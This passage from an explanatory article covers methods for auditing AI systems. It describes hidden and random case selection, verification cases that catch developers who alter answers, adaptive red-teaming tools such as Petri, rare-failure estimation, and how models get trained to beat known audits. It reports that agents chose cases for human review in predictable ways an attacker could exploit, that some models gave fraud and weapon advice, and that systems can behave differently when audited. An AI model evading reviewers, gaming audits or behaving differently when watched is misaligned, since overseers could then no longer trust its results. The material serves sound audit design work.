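An audit date stops being private once the auditor starts making arrangements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) addresses this problem in its proposal for a different kind of audit, in which staff at AI companies have to show that they understand the research AI does for them. The auditors choose a piece of work and study it without telling the people responsible. They then arrange a meeting at too short notice for those people to learn what they should already have known. If the company lets the deadline pass, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess". Until the meeting takes place, the work faces the same restrictions as if it had failed, so the company gains very little by stalling.

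Bodkin and colleagues also use the reasoning behind the rule of three to calculate how many randomly chosen pieces of work auditors must examine to have a good chance of finding at least one failure. If a quarter of the work would fail, nine audits give a 90% chance and 17 give a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, the same chances require 45 and 90 audits. Few auditors could manage 90, so Bodkin and colleagues would let them choose much of the work by its apparent risk and select a portion at random so that they can follow trends.

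An auditor testing a public chatbot through an ordinary account doesn't have to give notice. Surprise tests of a company's internal systems are harder because someone has to grant access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators within AI companies, and notes that they could start work sooner after an incident because they would already know the systems and the legal agreements may be in place. The same arrangement would make surprise tests practical, although staff in the same building may notice what the evaluators are preparing.

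### Retrieving answers in private

Keeping the choice of cases private is harder than keeping a date private, because a developer normally has to see a question to answer it. Godinot and colleagues get round this with a four-step protocol that makes the developer answer many more questions than the auditor will use.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate pool. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for cases to add or remove so that the pool is more representative.
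2. The developer runs its system on every case in the pool and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the answers. The digest doesn't reveal them, but it lets the auditor detect any later change.
3. The auditor draws the audit set from the pool at random, without telling the developer which cases it has drawn, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the measured quantity from them and passes or fails the system.

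The third step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the stored answers to five cases are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. It writes down the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and encrypts each one separately, so that the developer can't tell the 1 from the zeros. Some kinds of encryption allow arithmetic on numbers that the person doing it can't read. The developer multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results:

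$$1\times 0 + 0\times 0 + 1\times 1 + 1\times 0 + 0\times 0 = 1.$$

The developer sees only an encrypted total, which it sends back for the auditor to decrypt. It has treated all five answers the same way, so it learns nothing about which one the auditor wanted.

Godinot and colleagues report that one retrieval from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, took about a millisecond. Retrieval from eight gigabytes took less than four seconds. The method is much faster than running a whole model on encrypted questions because only the lookup is encrypted. The developer still has to run its system on the entire pool, but can do so without encryption.

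The protocol secures part of the independence that random sampling requires. The developer fixes its answers before the auditor retrieves any of them, so they can't depend on which cases the auditor draws. However, a developer that knows all 2,000 cases in a pool can still store answers for the auditor that differ from those it gives its users, and the retrieval step won't reveal this.

### Verification cases

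To catch such a developer, the auditor can include verification cases, for which it already knows the system's ordinary answers from another source. For example, it might submit a loan application through the lender's public website and later retrieve the answer to the same application in the audit. If the two answers differ and the system normally answers consistently, the developer has probably altered one of them.

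If the developer has altered $m$ of the $n$ answers, and the auditor has $k$ verification cases, Godinot and colleagues put the chance of detection at

$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a verification case and so treats it like any other. Each verification case then exposes the alteration with probability $q\,m/n$, and the developer escapes detection only if none of the $k$ cases exposes it. When the auditor draws its cases privately from a pool, the pool size $N$ replaces $n$.

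Suppose the developer recognises one verification case in five, so $q=0.8$. If it has altered 5% of the answers, 50 verification cases have an 87% chance of exposing the changes. If it has altered 0.5%, the chance is 18%.

The auditor has some control over $q$. A developer that keeps logs can search them for cases in the pool that somebody has submitted before, and leave the answers to those cases unchanged. The auditor should therefore collect the ordinary answers with queries that look like other traffic, or get them from real users who have agreed to share theirs. Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking people to label the cases. A mismatch with a label is weaker evidence of tampering, because the label shows what the answer should have been, and the system may simply have made an error.

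Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to their models of real datasets. The auditor tolerates half the gap between two groups, and the developer has to hide the rest. The pool contains twice as many cases as the audit set. The table shows the results with 50 verification cases.

| Dataset and groups compared | Answers altered, known audit set | Answers altered, private draw | Detection, known audit set | Detection, private draw |
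|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records (COMPAS), race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal records (COMPAS), gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card clients, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card clients, age | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| Credit card clients, education | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit card clients, marital status | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech (HateDay), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

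The private draw raises the chance of detection in every row and nearly doubles it in several, but the developer also makes larger changes in that column. It removes the whole gap under a private draw, compared with half under a known audit set, which is just enough to pass. Godinot and colleagues explain that in some settings the tolerance was too small for the safety margin in their theorem, so they counted the changes needed to bring the gap to zero. Their published figures imply that this happened in all seven settings. Removing the whole gap means altering twice the share of the answers, which accounts for the higher chance of detection.

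A developer wouldn't have to go so far. For race in the criminal records, a standard approximation (the normal distribution) suggests that altering about 94 answers would give it an 80% chance of passing, the target Godinot and colleagues set. The 50 verification cases would then expose the developer about 75% of the time, which is better than the 68% for a known audit set but well short of 90%.

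### Fitting the pool instead of the draw

Suppose a pool contains 2,000 cases, 1,000 from each of two groups, and the auditor privately draws 200 from each. The gap between the groups is one percentage point more than the auditor tolerates. As an earlier section showed, a developer that knew the 400 cases could pass by changing two answers.

If the developer knows only the pool, each changed answer moves a group's rate in the pool by a tenth of a percentage point, so the developer has to change ten answers instead of two to bring the gap down to the tolerance. The share of answers changed is still 0.5%, so a verification case is no more likely to expose the developer.

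Ten changes would not make the developer safe, however. With the gap in the pool exactly at the tolerance, the gap in the audit set is about as likely to fall above it as below, so the developer passes roughly half the time. To pass more reliably, it needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that a developer will pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it makes the most effective changes and their number is

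$$m=\left\lceil\left(|d_C|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}\right\rceil.$$

In this formula $d_C$ is the true gap in the pool and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. The smaller group has $N_{\min}$ cases in the pool and $n_{\min}$ in the audit set. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is 0.209, and the formula gives

$$(0.01+0.209)\times 1{,}000\approx 220$$

changed answers. Only ten of these remove the excess gap, and the rest are safety margin.

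The theorem shows that 220 changed answers are enough, but fewer might be, so the protocol does not necessarily force a developer to change that many. Godinot and colleagues reduce the number to 198 in an appendix by taking into account that the auditor draws a fifth of the pool. The normal approximation gives about 84.

| What the developer does | Answers changed | Share of answers | Detection with 50 verification cases |
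|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a known audit set of 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Brings the pool to the tolerance | 10 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Aims for a 95% chance of passing, normal approximation | 84 | 4.2% | 82% |
| Aims for a 95% chance of passing, theorem | 220 | 11% | 99% |

The developer also cannot achieve the theorem's margin unless the auditor is very lenient. The gap in the pool would have to be 0.209 below the tolerance, and because the gap cannot be negative, the tolerance must be at least 0.209, or about 21 percentage points. The smaller margin from the normal approximation still requires a tolerance of about 9 points.

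With a more realistic tolerance of 5 points, chance strongly affects the result, because the gap in an audit set of 400 cases has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A developer that changed nothing would pass about 40% of the time, while a developer with no gap in the pool would fail about a quarter of its audits. The uncertainty that makes cheating harder therefore also harms honest developers. If the auditor drew 1,000 cases, the developer with no gap would fail only about 2.5% of the time, but a dishonest one could have a 95% chance of passing after changing about 47 answers.

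A hidden draw therefore prevents a developer from fitting its model to the drawn cases, but the developer can still fit it to the whole pool. Hiding the draw is useful anyway because it rules out the easiest form of cheating, in which the developer looks at the audit set and changes the two answers that matter. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that a future protocol could run a committed model on encrypted questions that the developer never sees. This would remove the need for a shared pool, but for now it is slow and often requires changes to the model.

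### Pool size and renewal

If the developer can fit the pool, the auditor has to make that difficult, most obviously by making the pool large. Suppose paying someone to write and check a safe answer to one question costs $20 (an invented figure). A developer could then store answers to 2,000 questions for $40,000, but a million answers would cost $20 million, and improving the system might be cheaper. A large pool gives less protection if another AI model can write the answers for almost nothing. It may give more where a correct answer needs an expert's judgement.

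A large pool needn't be much more expensive for the auditor to use than a small one, because the auditor grades only the answers it draws. A test for gaps between groups doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

A large pool of test questions is little help if the developer wrote them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China's internet regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, according to an extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. An official who picked at random from such a list would still be using the company's own questions.

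The national standard now in force, from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets much smaller minimum sizes for its three question banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum number drawn | Share drawn at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions meant to provoke risky answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | 60% |

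The bank sizes and the draws are in an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% pass mark for the first bank is in the main text. For that bank, the appendix describes two checks, each on at least 1,000 randomly selected questions. People grade the answers in one check, and keyword lists or classifiers grade them in the other. The model must reach 90% in both.

Drawing half of a bank at a time uses it up quickly. If the developer logs the questions in each audit and nobody replaces them, the share of the bank it has seen after $j$ audits is on average

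$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^j.$$

If each audit draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, the developer will have seen 50% of the bank after one audit, 75% after two and 88% after three. With a bank of 20,000, the developer would have seen only 40% after ten audits. In Godinot and colleagues' protocol, the developer sees the whole pool in the first audit, even if the auditor retrieves only a few answers, so the auditor should use each pool only once.

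The Chinese standard sets no minimum number of new questions for its monthly updates, and that number matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot gives risky answers to 20% of the questions of this kind, and its developer has corrected its answers to every question already in the bank, without any benefit for new ones. If a share $r$ of the bank is new, the auditor will observe a failure rate of about

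$$r\times 20\%.$$

When a tenth of the bank is new, the observed failure rate is 2%, well below the 10% that the standard allows, so the chatbot passes. The auditor would have to replace more than half of the questions before the expected failure rate exceeded 10%.

The auditor could find the problem with far fewer new questions by reporting the results for new and old questions separately. If a tenth of the bank is new, a draw of 1,000 will include about 100 new questions, and the chatbot will fail about 20 of them while passing all the old ones. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, though the auditor should check that the new questions aren't harder than the old ones.

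The make-up of the pool matters as well as its size. A developer can hide a gap between groups with the fewest changes by making them in the smaller group, so adding cases only from the larger one gives no protection. Detection rates are low in the hate-speech example because the smaller group and the gap to hide are both very small. Godinot and colleagues recommend building a pool with plenty of cases from every group and drawing enough from each.

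### Where the random numbers come from

An auditor that uses AI agents to run its tests might also let them choose the cases. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that this can fail badly. They gave four AI models a series of invented customer requests, one at a time, and told them to send about 1% at random to a human reviewer, regardless of content. Each request had an identifier, a long string of digits and letters that can be read as a number.

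In one batch of 1,008 requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol selected 17 for review. It chose 17 of the 18 requests with identifiers in the lowest 1% of possible values and none of the other 990, although the overall rate of 1.7% looks roughly right. Anybody who knew this and could choose a request's identifier could keep that request away from the reviewer.

The other three models selected too few requests. In an earlier batch of the same size, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none, Claude Sonnet 5 selected two and GPT-6 Luna selected four. When Ezaki and colleagues removed the identifiers, none of the four models selected anything in 384 answers. The models also selected nothing when told not to use the identifier or any other part of the request.

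Identifiers that begin with the time of creation caused a different failure. Identifiers created on the same day in September 2026 have nearly the same value, about 0.64% of the way through the possible range. Ezaki and colleagues wrote such identifiers without hyphens, and GPT-6 Sol sent 37 of 48 requests to the reviewer when the target was 1% and none when it was 0.5%.

Using several agents doesn't solve the problem. In a related task, groups of four GPT-6 Sol agents that couldn't communicate each decided whether to take part in something, with a target of one in three taking part. When all four saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of the groups, compared with about 19% expected if they had chosen independently.

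These were single decisions on artificial requests, mostly with one wording of the instructions, and nobody tried to exploit the pattern. The rules also changed with details such as the name of the identifier field, so an attacker couldn't count on them. Still, the right selection rate isn't evidence that the selection was random, so an auditor should also check whether anything visible in the cases predicts which ones the agent picks.

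The remedy is to supply random numbers from ordinary software. When each request came with such a number, all four models selected the six requests whose number fell below the 1% mark, and they followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers in trusted code. An auditor can also have that code make the selection, so that the agent only runs the tests.

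Ordinary software can be predictable too. Most random number generators start from a number called a seed and always produce the same sequence from it. Burnat and Davidson's public schedule uses the seed 42, so anyone who runs their program gets the same four rounds. This helps others check the research, but an auditor that did the same would let developers predict its schedule.

The developer may also suspect that the auditor chose unfavourable cases on purpose and only claims to have drawn them at random. The auditor can use cryptography to keep the draw secret beforehand and prove it fair afterwards. At the start of the year, it picks a long secret number and publishes a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the number. After a public random event, such as a national lottery draw, it feeds the secret number and the lottery result into a published program that selects the cases and dates. The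 developer can't predict the selection without the secret number. Because the auditor commits to that number before the lottery, it also can't try out different numbers until one gives a selection it likes.

At the end of the year, the auditor publishes the secret number, and anyone who has the pool can rerun the program to check the draw. This also reveals which cases the auditor drew. If the auditor wants to use them again, it can show the number to an independent reviewer instead.

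## Adversarial test generation

Adversarial test generation searches for failures by using the results of earlier test cases to choose later ones. An auditor who wants to find rare failures has to search for them, because a random draw turns them up only as often as they occur. The developer also has no fixed list of cases to prepare for, because even the auditor doesn't know the later cases when the audit begins.

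### The search loop

The search repeats five steps.

1. Propose some cases.
2. Run them on the system.
3. Score the answers.
4. Use the scores to choose the next cases.
5. Confirm the failures.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 20 varied questions about medicines and gets two dangerous answers, both about children. The auditor then asks 20 questions about children and gets the worst answers when the question leaves out the child's weight. After that, the auditor concentrates on questions that omit the weight.

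The last step is easy to neglect, but it matters because a search that tries many things will find some apparent failures by luck. If an auditor tests 200 groups of questions with 16 questions each, and the system's true failure rate is 5% in every group, there is a 75% chance that at least one group will show four or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 25%. Retesting that group with fresh questions would show that it fails no more often than the others.

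The grader may also have been wrong. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that examines AI-written programs that have already passed a benchmark's tests, and its confirmation step is unusually strict. One AI agent looks for requirements that a program may violate and writes new tests for them. The tool keeps a new test only if a known correct solution passes it. If the program fails the test, a second agent checks that the task really asked for the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 passing programs, 1,545 (34.4%) failed a confirmed test. Anyone can rerun these tests, which would be valuable in a dispute with a developer. Most audits have no known correct solution to check against, so an auditor may have to repeat the question and ask a person to judge the answers.

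### People, language models and search over groups

Human testers bring knowledge that a program may lack. In one experiment described below, the tester who already knew a system's weak spots needed the fewest cases to expose them. But people are slow, and they must start again with each new version. Yao and colleagues cite a manual review that cut an AI programming agent's measured success rate from 12.47% to 3.97% by excluding solutions that had passed only because of weak tests or leaked answers. Repeating such a review for every agent and every run would be impractical.

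Language models can write and run tests much faster. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a short instruction describing a scenario, and a language model (the tester) plays the users and simulates the tools that the audited model can call. The tester adapts to each reply. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that it can normally also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model then scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

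Many automated searches find a single oddly worded prompt that no real user would type. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for whole groups of questions instead. Using 1.4 million public user queries, they trained one model to describe groups, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, and another to write natural questions that fit a description. One of their two search methods keeps the five questions with the worst answers, asks a language model what they have in common, and writes new questions that share some or all of those features to find out which ones matter.

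With 102,400 questions per search, both methods found groups of questions that drew much worse responses than those found by random sampling. Some of the questions were innocent. When users asked GPT-4.1 Mini for a list of prison survival tools, it often recommended improvised blades and lockpicks. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested odometer tampering and insurance fraud when users asked for "grey market" car business ideas, which are unofficial but legal. A developer who fixes the responses to one of these groups helps everyone who asks such questions, which is far more people than would benefit from blocking a single strange prompt.

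### How much the tester matters

The second version of Petri came with 181 scenarios. Anthropic ran each one with two testers and had three models score every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores for each audited model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models available in January 2026. But Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour being scored, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

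Adversarial test results depend on the tester. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a tool that audits AI agents running real commands in a live environment, using a tester trained for this. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.1 for harm and risk under ANCHOR, but 13.0 under Petri, another auditing tool. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger tester didn't close the gap. An auditor who had used only Petri would have thought this model fairly safe.

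Even small changes to a testing tool can improve a model's scores when the model itself has not changed. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri's tester a codebase to work with sometimes reduced the bad behaviour it provoked. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities to do so were less obvious and the models missed them.

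### Three conclusions from a search

An auditor might want to draw any of three conclusions, and each requires different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | One confirmed failure |
| The system fails in this share of uses | Cases with known chances of selection from real use |
| No sizeable group of uses fails too often | A search that would probably have found such a group |

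An adversarial search is very good at showing that a system can give a dangerous answer. It doesn't matter how the auditor found the answer if the system really gives it, and some laws may forbid the answer however rare it is.

The share of tests that fail in a search does not measure how often the system fails in use, because it depends on which cases the search tests. The invented assistant from the section on representative samples fails in 0.5% of routine cases, 2% of financial ones and 10% of medical ones, or 0.655% of all uses. A search that soon finds the medical failures might put 80% of its tests there and 10% in each of the other groups, and 8.25% of its tests would fail. In a less effective search, with 30% of tests in medicine and 35% in each of the other groups, 3.9% would fail. The assistant is the same in both searches, so the difference reflects only the quality of the search.

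Weighting the groups by their share of use wouldn't fully correct this, because a good search also moves towards the hardest questions within each group.

TESTJACK's 34.4% is a meaningful frequency because the tool examined every passing program in the collection and searched only for a test that each one might fail. The same approach would work in other audits. For example, an auditor could draw 500 of a chatbot's real answers at random and have an AI agent search each one for errors. The share with confirmed errors would estimate how often the chatbot makes errors that the agent can find.

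### Valid conclusions from an adaptive search

The third conclusion, that no sizeable group fails too often, is harder to test. An auditor who keeps changing where to look, and stops when the results seem convincing, violates the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. If the auditor recalculates an ordinary p-value (a measure of how surprising the results would be if the system met the standard) after every case, it will eventually look significant even for a system that exactly meets the standard. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that lets auditors choose cases and stop in this way.

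They set up two opposed hypotheses. The system's hypothesis is that every group that accounts for more than a chosen share of use, such as 5%, meets a performance target. The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of $m$ cases, its search will settle on a group that misses the target. The system fails the audit if there is evidence against its hypothesis, and passes if there is evidence against the auditor's.

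The method treats each test as a bet. The auditor starts with a score of 1, picks a group that it suspects, draws a random case from that group and runs it. The score then changes by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{probability of this result if the system does badly}}{\text{probability of this result if it just meets the target}}.$$

Suppose the target is 90% correct and the auditor bets on a group where only 70% are correct. A failure has a probability of 30% under the bet and 10% under the target, so it multiplies the score by 3. A success multiplies it by $0.7/0.9$, or $7/9$. After four failures and five successes, the score is

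$$3^4\times\left(\frac79\right)^5\approx 23.$$

The results might arrive like this:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Score | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 23.1 |

The auditor stops when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the risk the auditor will accept of failing a sound system. For a 5% risk the threshold is 20, so the system fails the audit at the ninth case.

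This works because the bet is fair at best. If a group just meets the target, the average multiplier is

$$0.1\times3+0.9\times\frac79=1,$$

and if the group does better, the average is below 1. So when every group meets the target, the score has no tendency to grow, whichever groups the auditor picks. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average can have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every case, change groups at will and stop at any time.

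The auditor can choose the groups during the audit, but it must draw each case at random from a group of at least the chosen size. The guarantee no longer applies if it picks the hardest question in the group instead. The result is a judgment of the system as a whole and doesn't estimate any failure rate, so it would be wrong to report that the system in the example fails 44% of the time.

A fixed bet of 70% works well only if the failing group's true rate is about 70%. At that rate, the auditor needs a little over 20 cases on average. If the rate is 80%, still well short of the target, the score grows so slowly that the auditor needs about 160 cases, and above roughly 81% the score tends to shrink. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the auditor adjust the bet as results come in.

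A slow start is another problem. If the auditor's first 20 cases all pass, the score falls to 0.007, and even a good bet afterwards needs about 33 cases to make up the loss and about 50 to reach the threshold. The auditor can remedy this by dividing the initial stake among many possible starting points, so that part of it is still unspent when the search finds a failure.

### What passing such an audit means

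A second score measures the evidence for a pass, starting only after the auditor has used its budget of $m$ cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass earlier, because the search might still find a failing group. Unlike the first score, this one rises with successes and falls with failures. If the auditor bets on a 95% success rate against the 90% target, each success multiplies the score by $19/18$ and each failure halves it. The score takes 56 successes in a row to reach 20, whereas three failures in a row are enough to fail the audit.

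By itself, a pass shows only that the search did not settle on a failing group. It certifies that the whole system is robust if the search is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a large enough failing group exists, the search will eventually concentrate on groups that miss the target. Some standard machine learning methods have this property, but nobody has shown that it holds for a person working from a list of ideas or a language model that writes its own questions. The guarantee is also weak, because the proof lets the budget grow without limit, while real budgets are small.

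Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions and let auditors test it on up to 250 cases. Auditors whose searches followed a fixed plan often passed the faulty system. Those passes were mathematically correct, because the searches had not found the problem, but a reader could easily take them as evidence of safety. An auditor who knew where the problem was could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

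The researchers also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. They set a target of 83% agreement with human readers, and the system reached 88% overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive search learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement, even though it had access only to the text and not to the categories.

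If the auditor invents its cases instead of drawing them from real use, both conclusions apply only to cases like those it invents. A failing group may be rarer in real use than the chosen minimum, and a system may pass only because the auditor left out the questions that real users find hardest to get answered.

### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are too rare for any of these searches to measure. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in a million attempts, plain sampling would take several million attempts to give even a rough estimate of that rate.

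Importance sampling offers a shortcut. The auditor samples from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, and then weights each result to undo the alteration. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the altered one does. If $f(y)$ is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from $n$ answers is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

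Suppose the altered model makes every dangerous answer 100,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its answers are dangerous. Then 1,000 attempts will produce about 100 dangerous answers, each with a weight of one in 100,000. The estimated rate for the original model is $100/1{,}000\times1/100{,}000$, or one in a million.

The method can give badly misleading estimates if the altered model makes only some kinds of failure more likely. Suppose 60% of the dangerous answers recommend too high a dose and 40% recommend the wrong drug, and the alteration makes only the dose errors more likely. Nearly every batch of 1,000 attempts will then give an estimate of about 0.6 in a million. Very occasionally, a batch will include a wrong-drug answer, which counts with its full weight of 1 and raises the estimate to one in 1,000. The estimates are right on average, but almost all are too low. *Rare Event Analysis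 of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the altered distribution can be a mixture of several distributions, which should help if each covers a different kind of failure.

Recent methods differ mainly in how they make failures more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts the model's internal activity in a harmful direction while it writes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report that this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful answers with a probability of about one in 10,000. Their own method retrains a copy of the model to fail more often, and limits the training when a few answers start to dominate the weights. In their most easily checked tests, on events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even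 with training included.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause an unmodified model partway through its answers, use its internal signals to judge which partial answers look most likely to end in failure, and devote more of the remaining attempts to those.

For the rarest events on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of Yang and colleagues' probability estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect whether a developer had halved the rate. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots have. They also had to choose events whose true probability they could calculate independently, which excludes events such as a dangerous medical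 answer.

These methods estimate how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, while others vary the prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) concentrates on prompts that are likely to trigger a particular output and then reweights them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that for the rarest outputs, such a search often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. An auditor could mistake that estimate for evidence that the model never produces the output.

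Jones and colleagues forecast worst-case risk by extrapolating from the riskiest questions in a small test. Across all their misuse settings, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a regulator, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

To estimate how often a system fails in real use, an auditor could draw prompts at random from the target population, estimate the failure probability for each one and average the results. This works if the risk is spread over many prompts, but if nearly all of it comes from a few rare ones, the sample will probably miss them, however precisely the auditor measures each prompt.

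Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, or at least the exact probabilities of its answers, which an auditor with black-box access doesn't have. It also requires an extremely reliable grader. If the true failure rate is one in ten million and the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, its errors will far outweigh the real failures in the estimate.

### When developers can run the generator

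Petri is free for anyone to use. A developer can't know which conversations a regulator's copy will produce, but it can generate thousands from the same distribution and train on them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner show how easily a model can be trained for a known audit. They had 12 AI agents spend a week training a model to do better in Petri audits covering ten kinds of bad behaviour, then repeated the experiment with a larger model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the first model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the second.

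The scores come from the same audit whose results the agents were trying to improve, so they can't show how much safer the models became in other situations. The agents could have lowered the scores further by making the models refuse more. The researchers had foreseen this and rejected any version that refused more harmless requests than the original did. Of the 73 versions of the first model that they rejected, 69 failed this check. One of these had closed 43% of the gap to a perfect score on the measure of whether a model helps with harmful projects, compared with 9% for the best version they accepted. A regulator that ran Petri without such a check would have preferred the rejected version.

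Training of this kind seems more likely to help users when the tests are varied. In a separate experiment, the agents worked on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. When they could see their score on only one test, they closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and the model got worse on a third (−11.9%). When they worked on three to five tests at once, their best methods also improved results on a further test they had never seen, for all ten kinds of bad behaviour. So a developer may well make real improvements by training against a broad generator, but if the generator is narrow, the model may learn only to handle the patterns in its tests.

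An auditor can vary a generator by writing new scenarios, switching to a different tester model or using another tool. *Petri Bloom*, from the non-profit Meridian Labs, describes a tool that generates a different set of tests for each initial configuration, and advises users to cite the full configuration with their results. A regulator could use such a public tool with a secret configuration and publish the configuration after retiring it. The test cases are easy to replace, so the regulator need not use any of them twice.

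A secret configuration offers less protection if it closely resembles the public one, because the developer will have trained on similar conversations. A different tester would be a stronger check. The large difference between Petri and ANCHOR suggests that a model can look safe to one tester and not to another, so a regulator might keep a specially trained tester that no developer can run. If a system does well with the public tester and badly with the private one, the developer may have trained for the public tester, or the private one may be harsher. Running both on a reference system that never trained on either would help to distinguish these explanations.

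Results are sensitive to the details of the tool, so an auditor who changes everything each year can't tell whether a system has improved. It would be sensible to keep one configuration fixed and secret for comparisons over time, and to vary the rest.

### An audit in two parts

An auditor who needs both to estimate the failure rate and to have a good chance of finding hidden problems should split their budget between a random sample from the target population and an adaptive search. The size of the random sample should be fixed in advance. The auditor can use failures in the sample as starting points for the search, but must not include anything the search finds in the estimate.

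Suppose the auditor of a medical chatbot can run 2,000 tests (the figures are invented). It runs 1,000 random cases and finds seven failures, so it estimates a failure rate of 0.7%, give or take half a percentage point. It uses 800 tests for an adversarial search, and the results suggest that the chatbot often gives dangerous doses when a user asks about a child without mentioning the child's weight. The auditor then uses the last 200 tests on new questions of this kind, drawn at random from usage logs, and the chatbot fails 80 of them.

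| Part | Tests | Failures | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 7 | About 0.7% of all uses fail |
| Adaptive search | 800 | 240 | Where to look, but no failure rate |
| Confirmation | 200 | 80 | About 40% of questions in this group fail |

If the logs also show that such questions make up 0.05% of use, these failures affect about 0.02% of all uses, or 200 a day if the chatbot is used a million times a day. The random sample had an 82% chance of containing none of these failures. But the auditor could not have learned from the search alone that the chatbot fails about 7,000 times a day in total, mostly for other reasons.

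How the auditor divides its budget between random sampling and searching for failures depends on the legal rule. A limit on the overall error rate calls for a large random sample, while a ban on a particular kind of harm calls for more searching. If the rule concerns sizeable groups, the auditor can run the search as a series of bets, drawing cases at random from each group it suspects.

If the search finds no faults, the auditor needs to know whether it could have found one. One way to check is to run the search on systems with known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools, including Petri, on models with hidden behaviours known to the researchers. A regulator could do the same with faults like those it fears, and publish how many its search found whenever it reports that an audit found no faults.

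## Checking that the audited system is the one users meet

An auditor can draw 1,000 hidden cases at random from the target population, grade them perfectly and still get the failure rate badly wrong if the system responds differently to the auditor than to its users. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of users' cases but only 0.5% of the auditor's. The auditor will see about five failures and report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. As the first section explained, testing more cases would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. The auditor has to prevent this difference or find a second source of answers that reveals it.

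### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

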